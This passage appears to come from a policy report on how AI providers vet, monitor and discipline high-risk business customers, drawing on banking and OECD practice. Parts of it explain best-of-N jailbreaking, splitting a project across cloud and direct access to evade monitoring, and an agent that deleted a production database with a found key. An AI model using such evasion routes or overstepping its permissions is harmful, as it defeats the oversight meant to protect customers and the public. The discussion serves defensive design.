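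Catastrophic outcomes cause a different problem, because the formula gives the same result for 100 certain losses of one unit each as for a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 100,000 units. The insurer can correct 100 overpayments and learn from them, but it may be unable to compensate anyone after a disaster. A reviewer also can't easily measure how well a control works against rare events. If clerks caught all 50 planted errors in a trial, their true miss rate could still be nearly 6 per cent. They would have to catch about 3,000 in a row to show with 95 per cent confidence that they miss fewer than one in a thousand. Even then, the planted errors might not resemble the one that causes the disaster.

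The Wolfsberg Group's crude remedy is never to rate a business's residual risk as low if its inherent risk is high, however good its controls. An AI provider could adopt this rule and also refuse any deployment in which one failed control could lead to catastrophe.

### An illustrative calculation

The figures in this example are invented because no provider has published the necessary data. Of 1,000 applicants, 100 are unprepared to manage their deployment. The provider's review fails 80 per cent of the unprepared applicants and 15 per cent of the prepared ones. So 215 applicants fail, of whom 80 (37 per cent) are unprepared, and 785 pass, of whom 20 (2.5 per cent) are unprepared.

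In this example, granting access produces one unit of benefit, and an unprepared customer causes 20 units of expected harm. If *p* is the probability that an applicant is unprepared, the expected net benefit of granting access is 1 − 20*p*, which is positive only when *p* is below 5 per cent. Without a review, every applicant has a 10 per cent chance of being unprepared, so nobody qualifies. Applicants who pass the review qualify because their chance of being unprepared is below 5 per cent.

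| Policy | Customers admitted | Share unprepared | Net benefit, in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everyone | 1,000 | 10% | −1,000 |
| Admit nobody | 0 | – | 0 |
| Admit those who pass | 785 | 2.5% | +385 |
| Admit those who pass, once applicants game the review | 825 | 7.3% | −375 |

The last row shows what happens if unprepared applicants learn what reviewers look for and the review catches only 40 per cent of them. An applicant who passes then has a 7.3 per cent chance of being unprepared, which is too high to justify access. The provider would do better to admit nobody or to change the test. To justify access, the review must catch more than about 60 per cent of unprepared applicants. Some indicators have badly misled buyers in other industries, so a provider shouldn't assume that its review catches that many.

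The access decision depends as much on the estimate of harm as on the quality of the review. The review can change the decision only if an unprepared customer would cause between about 2.7 and 39 units of harm, so reviewers should spend their time on cases in that range. Below it, the provider should admit even customers who fail the review, so a questionnaire is enough. Above it, the provider should refuse even customers who pass, and would need a much better test or a safer version of the deployment to admit them.

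### Conditions that can replace refusal

Of the 215 applicants who fail, 135 are prepared, so refusing all of them loses a good deal of benefit. The provider might instead offer a restricted service that gives half the benefit and limits the expected harm from an unprepared customer to one unit. For an applicant with a 37 per cent chance of being unprepared, the expected gain is small, at 0.5 − 0.37 = 0.13. A condition is worthwhile if it reduces harm by much more than it reduces benefit, which usually means matching it to what the customer can't do.

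| Gap in capacity | Condition | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the expertise to handle a dangerous capability | Narrower capability, such as a weaker model or finished results only | The customer may need exactly what is missing |
| The customer is slow to notice mistakes | A usage cap | It doesn't prevent a single disastrous act |
| Staff can't set permissions properly | Restricted tools, such as read-only access to records | Staff have to finish the job by hand |
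| The organisation has never run an agent | A pilot in one office, with targets set beforehand | Staff may be more careful during the pilot than afterwards |
| Staff are competent, but nobody checks consequential actions | Human approval before the agent acts | A tired reviewer may approve everything |
| There are no logs, or nobody reads them | Monitoring run by the provider | The provider can't tell whether a payment was correct |

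A usage cap is simple to apply. If the provider let the second insurer process only 10,000 claims a year, the agent would make about ten bad payments, as many as get past the clerks at the first insurer. But the second insurer would also lose nine-tenths of the benefit. A cap would not have protected PocketOS, where the agent deleted the database in nine seconds. Restricting the agent's tools would have worked, because it could not have deleted the database even after finding the key.

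Anthropic and OpenAI already attach conditions of this kind to their security programmes. By default, Anthropic approves organisations only for work on their own systems, and a firm that wants to serve clients needs separate approval for each service. The conditions tighten as clients get more direct access to the model. A firm can apply to run a service in which its own staff operate Claude and clients see only finished work. For products that clients use themselves but can't direct, Anthropic accepts applications only at its lowest tier, and it doesn't yet accept any for products in which clients can prompt the model. With some exemptions, participants must also let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. OpenAI bars customers from using Daybreak access in products for outsiders, and an administrator must enable the relaxed safeguards before they take effect.

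Who enforces a condition also matters. A provider can cap usage or withhold a model on its own, but it usually can't make a customer keep a human approval step unless the agent runs on the provider's platform. A willing but inexperienced customer will probably keep to a condition that it has to enforce itself. If a customer seems unwilling, the provider should rely on conditions it can enforce alone.

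A provider should defer its decision when an applicant is close to qualifying and can say when it will qualify, such as the insurer that is hiring clerks in March. The provider should state what evidence would settle the decision, because otherwise the deferral becomes an unexplained refusal. It should refuse outright when the customer has lied, or when even the most restricted form of access that would still be useful to the customer is too dangerous.

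### Small firms, newcomers and poorer countries

A review that fails 15 per cent of prepared applicants may fail some groups far more often than others. Carter and Butchello warn that measures of legitimacy are often biased against newer and less wealthy organisations, particularly in the Global South. A five-person firm may manage its agent very well and still have no annual report, no SOC 2 report and nobody to fill in the forms. Banks have a similar problem. The Wolfsberg Group's *Guidance on the Risk-Based Approach* treats newly formed companies and links to higher-risk countries as possible signs of risk, while companies listed on a stock exchange may qualify for lighter checks. A customer's country may help an AI provider judge the danger that somebody will divert the model to another use, but it is very little help in judging whether the customer's engineers can configure a log.

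Suppose that in the illustrative example one-sixth of applicants are newcomers, and that they are as likely to be prepared as everyone else. If the review fails 40 per cent of prepared newcomers and 10 per cent of prepared established firms, it still fails 15 per cent of prepared applicants overall, but newcomers make up 60 of the 135 applicants who fail by mistake. Failing is also weaker evidence against a newcomer, who then has an 18 per cent chance of being unprepared, compared with 47 per cent for an established firm. A provider that treats the two results alike is therefore too harsh on newcomers even by its own standard. Neither group qualifies for full access after failing, but milder restrictions would be enough for newcomers.

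A provider can accept other kinds of proof, as Anthropic does for small testing firms that lack the usual credentials. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes that research institutions vouch for their own scientists and take responsibility for vetting them. A trade association could do the same for small companies if it faced a penalty for vouching carelessly. Vouching wouldn't help people who belong to no institution, though. Direct tests may be the fairest alternative, because small firms can produce the log of a particular payment as easily as large firms can.

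Carter and Butchello also suggest accepting a reasonable explanation when an applicant lacks the standard evidence. One of the experts they interviewed wanted a person, not an automatic check, to weigh the explanation. Accepting explanations would help unusual applicants, but it would also give reviewers more discretion, and they may find an explanation more reasonable when it comes in fluent English from a familiar university.

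A lower starting tier lets a newcomer build a record. OpenAI advises most security teams to start with Daybreak Blue, so a small firm that begins there is not obviously at a disadvantage. But the lower tier has to produce evidence that counts towards access to the higher one. A firm can't show that it supervises agents safely if its tier doesn't allow them, so the provider would have to offer a supervised pilot.

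The provider can also help applicants improve. According to Hoodline's *Claude Cash Blitz* (2026), Anthropic has offered state and local bodies in the United States $100,000 each in credits, along with training and support, to find and fix flaws in their systems. The package is worth $15 million, so at most 150 bodies could receive the full amount. However, credits pay for using the model, and a town with two IT staff may have more need of someone to act on the model's findings. Applicants may also need information from the provider. Williams and colleagues point out that companies that modify a model may be unable to manage the risks if they know too little about the original model. A provider shouldn't fail a customer for a poor risk assessment if the provider withheld the information needed for a good one.

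Rejected applicants should at least learn which reason applied, so that they know whether they can fix the problem. In October 2026 Anthropic published the kinds of reason for which it might refuse access to its cyber programme. They include work outside the programme's defensive purpose, an identity that Anthropic can't confirm, and a customer base that is mainly military, intelligence or law enforcement. Anthropic also considers the legal environment, including the risk that somebody could compel the organisation to hand over its access. An applicant can't change its country's laws, but it can correct a registration number if it knows that was the problem. A provider can safely tell a customer that its logs were inadequate, but it has good reason to say less if it suspects forgery.

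Letting applicants reapply gives honest ones a remedy, but it also weakens the review. In the illustrative example, an unprepared applicant has a one-in-five chance of passing. If four attempts were independent, its chance of passing at least once would be 59 per cent. If everyone tried up to four times, 6.2 per cent of those who eventually passed would be unprepared, above the 5 per cent limit. Reviewers can prevent much of this by keeping earlier applications and asking applicants what has changed.

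Repeated attempts to pass an assessment can be a warning sign. In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl studied a lender that relied entirely on recorded facts and paid its loan officers by volume. Officers increasingly ran an application through the system several times to get it over the cut-off, and loans that had taken more attempts were more likely to default.

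### Who inside the provider should decide

A provider's sales staff gain when the company approves a customer, as do loan officers who are paid according to how much they lend. *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) measured the effect of this incentive at one of the largest American commercial banks. In 2005 the bank told about half of its small-business loan officers in New England to seek new customers as well as judge applications. It cut their fixed salaries by a fifth and added a bonus that depended mainly on how much they lent. The data covered more than 30,000 applications and more than 130 officers. Compared with colleagues on fixed pay, the officers with bonuses made 31 per cent more loans, and the loans were 15 per cent larger. Their default rate rose by 24 per cent.

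The additional loans looked no worse in the recorded data. Agarwal and Ben-David infer that the officers had stopped acting on unfavourable things they learned about applicants that weren't in that data. The bank's model for predicting defaults also lost its predictive power for these loans. The bank assigned officers to the bonus according to which of two old personnel systems held their records. This wasn't random, but the two groups' loans had looked alike the year before.

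The bank had two safeguards that an AI provider might think sufficient. An officer could lose the bonus if a later review found more than 5 per cent of approvals unsatisfactory. Each decision also went through a committee that included the branch manager, whose pay didn't depend on the officers' bonuses. Defaults still rose, perhaps because the committee relied on the officer for information that wasn't on the forms. Giving another department final approval may therefore achieve little if the salesperson still interviews the customer and writes the summary.

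A separate risk team whose pay doesn't depend on revenue should gather the evidence directly from the customer and make the access decision. Sales staff can explain what the customer wants and help it prepare. The OECD's advice on sales incentives may still help, but the bank's experience suggests that making sales bonuses depend partly on a quality test is a weak protection.

Managers will sometimes want to overrule a reviewer. The Wolfsberg Group accepts that banks need such overrides, but requires a documented reason and approval from someone authorized to give it. It also regards overrides that lower a risk rating as harder to justify than those that raise one. An AI provider could also bar anyone responsible for revenue from the customer from approving an override.

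A risk team can also refuse too many customers. Its members will hear about every approved customer that causes an incident, but they will rarely learn that a company they refused would have been careful. In the illustrative example, a team that refused everyone would never see an incident but would forgo 385 units of benefit. To find out how often the team refuses careful companies, the provider could give a random sample of refused applications to a second reviewer who doesn't know the first decision.

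## Checking customers after access is granted

An access decision reflects the customer on the day of the review. Afterwards, the manager who could shut down the first insurer's agent may take another job. The claims department may let the agent cancel policies as well as pay claims. The next version of the model may be able to do things that nobody considered at approval, or someone may steal the insurer's API key.

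Even a slow decline in customers' preparedness matters. In the illustrative example, the provider admits 785 customers, of whom 20 are unprepared. Suppose that each month 1 per cent of the prepared customers lose the capacity to manage the risk, because their reviewers leave or their agents begin doing things their controls don't cover. The unprepared share of the 785 would be 4.5 per cent after two months, 5.4 per cent after three and nearly 14 per cent after a year. Access stops being worthwhile before the share reaches 5.4 per cent, so an annual review, which banks consider frequent, would come about nine months too late.

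### What should trigger a new assessment

A provider would do better to reassess a customer when something happens that could alter the risk or the customer's ability to manage it. If it repeated the full review every quarter, most reviews would find that nothing had changed. It should still review high-risk customers every year to catch changes it missed.

| Event | What to reassess | How the provider would find out |
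|---|---|---|
| The accountable executive or the agent's supervisor leaves | Commitment and competence | The customer has to report it |
| The agent gets a new tool or wider permissions | Inherent risk | New tools may show up in requests; permissions usually don't |
| The product reaches new users, such as children | Inherent risk | The customer has to report it, though prompts may give a hint |
| The customer moves to a more capable model | Inherent risk | The provider's own records |
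| Somebody steals a credential, or the agent causes an accident | Competence | Monitoring, the press or the customer's report |
| Another company buys the customer | Identity first, then the rest | Public registers or the customer's report |
| Use rises sharply or changes in kind | Purpose and inherent risk | Usage records |
| The customer ignores repeated warnings | Commitment | The provider's own correspondence |

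The new assessment can be limited to what has changed. If an agent gets a new tool, the provider needs to review permissions and approvals but doesn't have to collect the business registration again.

OpenAI requires a separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber even from organisations that already have Daybreak Red, whereas Anthropic's cyber tiers cover its models from certain versions onwards. A team approved while Mythos 5.1 was the newest model therefore apparently got Mythos 5.2 without another review. This saves paperwork and is reasonable if each version is only slightly more capable than the last, but several small improvements can add up to capabilities that the reviewers never considered. Anthropic also lets approved organisations link more cloud accounts without reapplying.

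Anthropic continuously checks whether customers still meet some conditions. According to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*, a programme applies only to traffic from workspaces that meet its requirements, so a workspace should lose access to the programme if an administrator re-enables a forbidden kind of key. But conditions that the customer only attests to, such as background checks, can lapse without Anthropic noticing.

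### What a provider can observe

A provider that stores a customer's requests can read the prompts and outputs, count the requests, and see when each one arrived and which account sent it. It can also see which tools an agent may use, because the customer's software describes them to the model.

The tools that a model uses often run outside the provider's systems. Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that its tools for running commands and editing files operate in the customer's environment. Anthropic could see the model's request to delete a folder and any result that the customer's software sent back, but not whether a clerk had approved the deletion or whether a backup existed. A provider also cannot tell from the traffic what people do with an output or whether the night shift follows the incident plan, so it has to ask or run a test to find out.

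Request volume alone is a weak sign of stolen access. If the first insurer sends one request for each of its 100,000 claims, it sends about 400 per working day. A thief who added 40 requests a day would raise the total by a tenth, which could look like a busy week. Prompts asking for malware would reveal the thief, provided the insurer had stated its purpose precisely at approval.

Some attacks are hard to recognise, even from the text of the requests, unless the provider looks at many requests together. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. If each variation had a 1 per cent chance of success, independently of the others, 300 variations would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. A filter that checked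 each request separately would mostly encounter failed attempts.

### Misuse and poor risk management

The best-of-N attacker is misusing the model, and so is a customer whose requests don't fit its declared work or who spreads a forbidden project over several accounts.

Poor risk management is harder to notice because the requests may contain nothing forbidden. An agent that only needs to read claims may have a tool for deleting records. Another may retry the same failed payment hundreds of times overnight without anyone stepping in. The text sent to the model may contain passwords. At PocketOS, the agent was reading code when it found the access key it later used to cause the damage. The key had probably passed through the model before the agent used it, so an automatic check for credentials might have caught it. Ignored warnings are perhaps the best evidence of poor risk management, since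 the provider knows exactly what it told the customer and when.

A provider that suspects deliberate misuse may have to restrict access before explaining why, because a warning would help the culprit hide. If it suspects negligence, it should first tell the customer what it saw and reassess the relevant controls. A stolen key can look like misuse by the customer, but a call to the customer's security contact will often establish which it is.

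Providers mostly look for misuse. Anthropic reserves the right to review or narrow access to its cyber programme if it sees activity that violates its policies. An insurer could dismiss half its clerks without violating those policies. OpenAI goes a little further. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) lists risks the company wants to detect, including an agent that keeps acting after someone tells it to stop.

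### Monitoring and confidentiality

Banks, hospitals and law firms often can't let a supplier keep their data, so many have negotiated zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider doesn't store prompts or outputs after answering. Under ZDR, Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, the automatic filters that check for harmful use, but it can't go back and compare the conversations.

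On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring that conversations with its most capable models, including Mythos and Fable, be retained for 30 days. Anthropic says none of its staff can read the stored conversations by default. If a classifier flags one, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a log that they can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless the law requires otherwise or a system has flagged it. It may keep flagged data for up to two years.

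Many regulated customers found this hard to accept. In September Anthropic announced an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, and promised eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and 5.1 until EFS was ready. Organisations with an exemption can also use the cyber programme without retention for work on their own systems. These exemptions are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's argument that analysing interactions one at a time and then discarding them is not sufficient. Anthropic also reports that some attempted misuse involved credentials stolen from enterprise customers, so even if a large bank deserves more trust than an unknown start-up, a thief could still misuse its account.

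Under EFS, the customer can keep the monitoring data in its account with Amazon, Microsoft or Google, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons capabilities and for signs of stolen credentials. They send any flags to the customer, whose staff investigate, so nobody at Anthropic has to read the content. Anthropic calls the stored material "Sealed Safety Data" in its technical documentation. The documentation already lists EFS as an arrangement, although the cyber programme's rules still describe it as not yet generally available.

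Customers lose some features under EFS. Anthropic refuses their new batch jobs and doesn't run sessions of Claude Managed Agents, its service for hosting agents, for them. An insurer that chose EFS would therefore have to run its payments agent elsewhere, where Anthropic would find it harder to enforce a human approval step.

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing (PSP) also looks for patterns across related interactions while the content stays in storage that the customer controls. The customer receives the full alert, but OpenAI receives only its category and severity, which it uses to decide whether to enforce its rules. Customers can choose to share the content if they appeal. OpenAI was testing PSP with early customers in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). It now requires PSP for GPT-6 Cyber projects that use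 ZDR.

OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw ZDR on particular models from specific customers after notifying them in writing. It can then impose one of the two other arrangements in the last two rows of the table.

| Arrangement | Where the content is | Who can investigate a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day retention | With Anthropic, or with the cloud host on some platforms | Approved reviewers |
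| EFS, with all its options on | The customer's cloud account | The customer |
| OpenAI's ZDR with PSP | Storage the customer controls | The customer; OpenAI sees category and severity |
| OpenAI's Private Retention with PSP | OpenAI's infrastructure, encrypted | Automated systems; no human review unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI's Safety Retention, for severe risks | OpenAI keeps what its classifiers flag | OpenAI's staff may read it |

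OpenAI makes an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse, which it keeps for manual review under every arrangement.

EFS protects confidentiality by giving the customer more of the work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to staff the alert queue. Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers, including the largest American banks, which already employ people to investigate insiders. The second insurer, which doesn't keep logs, would probably leave its alerts unread. Before turning off its own human review, a provider should therefore check that the customer has somebody to review the alerts, and that this person can investigate senior managers.

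Under PSP, OpenAI still has its own signal, so it can act if a customer ignores a serious alert. But that signal contains little more than a label, so OpenAI may not be able to distinguish a severe cyber alert about a bank's red team from one about a thief using the bank's account.

Either provider could learn about a customer's capacity without reading any content by recording how long the customer takes to resolve an alert and whether the same problem returns. It could also send a harmless test alert and see if anybody answers. Neither company's announcement mentions these checks.

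Customers need some assurance that the automated system does only what the provider promises. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI's Sai Deep Tetali proposes technical guarantees such as confidential computing, which protects data while a computer processes it, and remote attestation, which provides cryptographic evidence of what software a machine is running. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges. Updates are difficult because evidence about one version of the software doesn't cover the next.

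### The customer's customers

People who use a customer's product may never have dealt with the model provider. How much that matters depends on what they can do with the model. If they can write their own prompts, the safeguards that the provider relaxed for a vetted company are in effect also relaxed for people nobody has vetted.

Anthropic's rules for serving clients through its cyber programme fit this logic. Companies need separate approvals to do so, and for now Anthropic will not consider "unconstrained" products, such as those that let clients write prompts. For a managed service, in which the applicant's own staff operate Claude, Anthropic requires those staff to review the results before the client gets them. For a constrained product, which clients can use but not direct, it requires data retention, probably because it would otherwise struggle to notice clients who found a way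 to prompt the model. Applicants for either must name a security contact and the company officer who signs off.

Anthropic aims to decide on these applications in about a week, and can remove a company that serves clients without approval. OpenAI bans customers from using Daybreak in products for outsiders, reselling it, or passing on outsiders' requests. It tells organisations that also serve the public to use Daybreak only for internal projects, and refers those with external uses to a separate partner programme.

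For ordinary products, providers depend on the customer to police its users. OpenAI makes customers with zero data retention (ZDR) responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies. The customer's competence matters most in these cases because OpenAI can see the least of what users do. Anthropic suggests that customers require users to sign up, and that they warn, slow down or suspend repeat violators. Customers can also attach a scrambled ID for each user to their requests, which lets Anthropic trace a violation to one user rather than to the product as a whole. Sending IDs is optional, and careless customers are presumably the least likely to do it.

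A newer system, described in Anthropic's *User Profiles*, gives Anthropic more detail by letting a platform register each of its end customers and mark every request with that customer's profile. Anthropic's *List User Profiles* shows that a profile can hold the end customer's name, country and account status, and whether it is an individual user or a company to which the platform resells Claude. Anthropic doesn't verify these details, but the platform can send the end customer a link to Anthropic's verification portal. The profile then shows whether Anthropic has approved the customer for a programme such as the cyber one. This verification is better evidence than the platform's description, because a reseller has a commercial reason to describe its clients favourably.

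### Cloud platforms and illicit resale

When customers reach a model through a cloud host, the host may monitor them instead of the model's developer. In June 2026, customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had to let it share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic before they could use Fable 5 on Bedrock. AWS later introduced a setting under which it reviews the content itself, and AWS's *Data retention* states that sharing content with model providers "is not supported today". According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, and its staff may review what the classifiers flag. For most OpenAI models it keeps only the flagged traffic, so it would have fewer records of a slow campaign of innocent-looking requests.

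Because of this split, an attacker could send half of a project through Bedrock and half directly to Anthropic, and neither company would hold the whole project. For now, Anthropic limits its cyber programme on Bedrock to organisations with a retention exemption, because Bedrock doesn't support the human review that the programme normally requires. On Google's Agent Platform, by contrast, participants have to turn on data sharing with Anthropic.

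When someone illicitly resells access to a model, the provider doesn't know who is using it. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) covers a November report by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Some of the attackers used illicitly resold access. A reseller may have stolen the account from a customer who was perhaps careless, or may be a customer breaking the rules for money.

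Either way, the provider can't learn anything about the person typing from the name on the account. Usage patterns may still reveal resale, for instance when one small firm's account handles unrelated jobs in several languages around the clock. A legitimate translation agency might look similar, so the provider should ask the customer before drawing conclusions. Short-lived credentials and lists of approved internet addresses make stolen access harder to sell, but they do less against a customer that willingly passes on other people's requests.

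### Reporting and audit clauses

Providers can't detect several of the events that should trigger a reassessment unless customers report them, so their contracts need to require reporting. OpenAI's programme for biology researchers contractually requires institutions to report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. The requirement doesn't cover accidents that involve neither.

OpenAI imposes broader duties on subcontractors that provide professional services. They must maintain a documented programme for managing information security and privacy risks, assess those risks at least once a year, and record how they decide to treat each one. They must also track repairs within a period that is reasonable for the risk's severity and likelihood. They need written approval to move customer data out of the customer's systems, and must show OpenAI the evidence on request. OpenAI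 pays these companies, so it can set terms for them more easily than for a customer that could buy from a competitor. Still, the clauses could cover the insurer's payments agent with little change beyond adding wrongful payments and refusals to the list of risks.

A contract for a high-risk deployment could require the insurer to report within 24 hours of first suspecting that somebody had stolen a credential or that the agent had exceeded its permissions, even if nobody was harmed. The deadline would run from suspicion because an investigation can take weeks. The contract could also require an account of the cause and the repair within a month, and notice of slower changes, such as a new owner or the departure of the person who can stop the agent, within ten working days. The provider should also promise not to penalise customers merely for making a prompt and honest report, because otherwise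 they will be slow to acknowledge their suspicions.

Audit rights can be equally specific. The provider could ask for the logs of a few payments at any time, and for an inspection by an independent auditor after a serious incident or a series of unanswered alerts. To protect policyholders, the auditor could read the files on the insurer's premises and report only the findings. A customer that builds products would need similar rights from its own high-risk users. Otherwise, an audit of Cursor's maker would not cover a company like PocketOS. Small firms could afford few such inspections, so the provider should pay for routine ones and charge the customer only when an audit follows a failure the customer could have prevented.

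## Pressing a high-risk customer to improve

A provider may find through monitoring or an audit that a customer it approved manages its risks badly. For example, the second insurer's payments agent might still have an administrator's password and still keep no logs. The provider could cut the insurer off, or it could try to get the insurer to fix these problems, which would protect policyholders and keep a useful product running. How much the provider should do depends partly on how much it contributes to the harm.

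### The supplier's share in the harm

The OECD expects more of a company the more closely it is involved in a harm.

| Involvement | What it means | What the OECD expects |
|---|---|---|
| Causing | The company's own activities produce the harm | Stop or prevent the harm, and remedy any that has occurred |
| Contributing | The company's activities produce the harm in combination with somebody else's, or substantially help or encourage another company to cause it | Stop contributing, remedy its share, and use leverage to reduce the remaining risk |
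| Directly linked | Another business causes the harm, which is connected to the company's products, services or operations | Use leverage to get that business to act, and build more leverage if necessary |

A developer causes harm if it trains a model on its users' private data without telling them and lets the model leak that data. In the OECD's example of contributing to harm, Company X sells worker-monitoring software to a firm with a record of union-busting. Company X does not contribute to harm when an academic institution secretly uses the same software on its own staff, because nothing about that buyer had suggested the risk.

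Company X would presumably still be directly linked to what the institution did, because the institution used its product to do it. That link matters once Company X finds out, because a company's involvement can change over time. In another OECD example, Company Y buys labelled medical images from a firm whose workers suffer psychologically from viewing them. Company Y is only directly linked to that harm at first, but if it keeps buying and does nothing about the harm, it may come to contribute to it. By the same reasoning, a provider that discovers in March that the second insurer's logs are missing, and still serves its agent in September with nothing changed, bears more responsibility than a provider that had no reason to suspect a problem.

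Following the OECD's guidance is voluntary, and a provider still has to work out what improvements to demand. Petterson reports in *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* that the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD criticised the guidance for lacking concrete recommendations on specific risks. The OECD does say it expects steady improvement, not perfection, and that companies shouldn't shift their own responsibilities onto others.

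### From a phone call to a final warning

The OECD suggests many ways to influence another business but doesn't rank them. A provider could arrange them from mildest to most severe.

| Step | What the provider might do about the second insurer |
|---|---|
| 1. Operational contact | Ask the engineer who runs the agent to replace the password |
| 2. Senior contact | Tell the chief operating officer what remains undone |
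| 3. Corrective action plan | Agree on repairs, dates and tests |
| 4. Training and technical help | Send a specialist to help set up the logging |
| 5. Commercial incentives | Offer a better price once the insurer passes the tests |
| 6. Restricted features or support | Withdraw the payment tool, so that the agent can only read claims |
| 7. Joint action | Work with other companies on a common standard for claims agents |
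| 8. Approach to regulators | Tell the insurance regulator about the risk |
| 9. Warning of termination | State when access will end and what would prevent it |

The early steps take little effort and help the provider find out what is preventing a fix. The engineer may be able to replace the password the same afternoon. If the engineer replies that nobody will pay to store the logs, the provider knows it has to talk to someone with a budget.

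The OECD advises companies to help write the corrective action plan, with clear timelines and measures of improvement. The second insurer's plan might include four fixes.

| Deadline | Repair | Test |
|---|---|---|
| One week | Replace the administrator's password with an account that can only read claims and propose payments | The agent tries to delete a dummy record and fails |
| Three weeks | Log every action | The insurer produces the entries for ten requests that the provider picks |
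| Two months | Have a clerk approve each payment | Clerks catch at least 45 of 50 planted errors |
| Three months | Give a named manager the authority to stop the agent | The manager stops it within 15 minutes of an unannounced call |

With tests this specific, the two companies can't easily disagree later about whether the insurer has "strengthened oversight". The plan should also state what the repairs will cost, as the IFC requires of its clients, and what will happen if the insurer misses a date. The OECD recommends that customers consult the people affected. The insurer could ask its clerks, who know which claims the agent handles badly, and a consumer group that hears from policyholders.

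On the invented figures, the agent would still make about 17 bad payments in the two months before the clerks started approving its payments. If the insurer can easily correct these mistakes, the agent can keep working. Otherwise, the provider should withhold the payment tool until the clerks are in place. The OECD allows a company either to continue a relationship while problems are fixed or to suspend it temporarily.

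The OECD suggests linking long-term contracts and future orders to good conduct, which is easier for a buyer than for a seller such as a model provider. A provider could instead lower its price for customers that pass the tests. It should offer the same price to customers that never needed an action plan, because otherwise it would reward companies for starting badly.

When a provider restricts a service, it should remove what makes the deployment dangerous. The OECD mentions withholding customer support, updates or the servers a product runs on. The second insurer's agent could do less harm without its payment tool, but it might do more without security updates.

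Joint action makes it harder for a customer to escape pressure by switching suppliers. But if several providers agreed to stop serving the insurer, a competition authority might treat the agreement as an illegal boycott. The OECD repeatedly reminds companies to stay within competition law. Providers are probably safer if they help an industry association write a public standard and then each decide on their own how to treat customers that don't meet it. They should take legal advice before exchanging customers' names.

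The provider's report to a regulator may still help after the insurer has moved to a competitor, because the regulator can inspect the insurer whichever model it uses. The provider needs contract terms that let it share what it has learned with the regulator. It should also expect customers to become less frank if it reports small failings.

A provider shouldn't always take the steps in order. Where severe harm is imminent or already happening, the OECD advises companies to halt deployment responsibly until they can manage the risk. FoloToy's bear was talking to children about matches, so a provider should stop such conversations first and negotiate a plan afterwards. It should also skip the early steps if the customer has lied, since a plan depends partly on what the customer reports. The small medical practice wants to restrict its booking agent but doesn't know how, so the provider should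 offer technical help on the first day, without threats.

A provider with limited staff should press hardest where one improvement would reach many people. The OECD calls companies with such reach "control points". They are relatively few, do business with many others, and often already face regulation and audits. The OECD's examples include chip makers and foundation models, but the maker of Cursor holds a similar position among Anthropic's customers. If it made Cursor's agents ask for confirmation before deleting a database, that could protect PocketOS and every other user who had left a key in the code.

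### What makes a customer comply

A customer that considers only money will comply if

cost of complying < loss from losing access × believed chance of losing it

A customer's expected loss from refusing to improve depends on how much worse its next-best option is than this provider's service, and on how likely the customer thinks it is to lose access if it refuses.

Suppose a customer's repairs would cost $2 million, and access to the provider's model is worth $10 million more to it than the next-best option. The customer believes it has a 30 per cent chance of losing access if it does nothing. Refusing would then cost it $3 million on average, so it makes the repairs. If a competing model improved and the advantage fell to $5 million, refusing would cost only $1.5 million on average, and the customer would do better to refuse.

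The provider could make up for the smaller advantage by making its warning more believable. The customer would comply if it thought the chance of losing access was above 40 per cent. Alternatively, the provider could give the customer technical help that reduced the cost of the repairs from $2 million to $1.4 million. Help and threats are therefore partly interchangeable. Help costs the provider money, but it is more likely to leave the customer competent to manage its own risks.

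The provider's past behaviour affects how likely customers think they are to lose access. If it has let several deadlines pass without acting, customers won't take its next warning very seriously. Unpredictable punishment also weakens the pressure to improve. If the customer thinks it has a 15 per cent chance of losing access even if it complies, the repairs lower its risk by only 15 percentage points, from 30 per cent. With the $10 million advantage, that reduction is worth $1.5 million, less than the repairs cost. A provider should therefore state exactly what will satisfy it and not add demands later.

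Some customers will consider faking the repairs. Suppose that real repairs would cost a customer $2 million, that false logs and a staged demonstration would cost $300,000, and that losing access to the model would cost $10 million. If the customer sees a 10 per cent chance that the provider will find out and end its access, faking would cost $1.3 million on average, less than real repairs. Real repairs become cheaper only when the chance of discovery is above 17 per cent, which is a reason for the provider to end each stage of a plan with a test it runs itself.

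### Open-weight models and shrinking leverage

A customer can download an open-weight model and run it on its own or rented computers, and the developer can't withdraw it. In December 2026 Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about three months. On that estimate, a customer satisfied with a leading closed model in September could replace it in December with an open-weight model of about the same ability.

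How much leverage a provider loses because of this depends on the customer's work. An insurer using a model to read claims may lose almost nothing by switching to one that is three months behind, apart from the expense of the switch, while a security team trying to find flaws before attackers do may lose a great deal. A customer that leaves also gives up other services it pays the provider for, such as hosting and support.

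Competing closed models also reduce a provider's leverage, particularly if their providers ask fewer questions. Four of the five providers that PIRG tried asked its testers no substantive questions. A provider probably has the most leverage just before it grants something the customer can't easily get elsewhere, such as a higher access tier. It should ask for the most important fixes then, because a customer that leaves later may run the same risky deployment where the provider can't see it.

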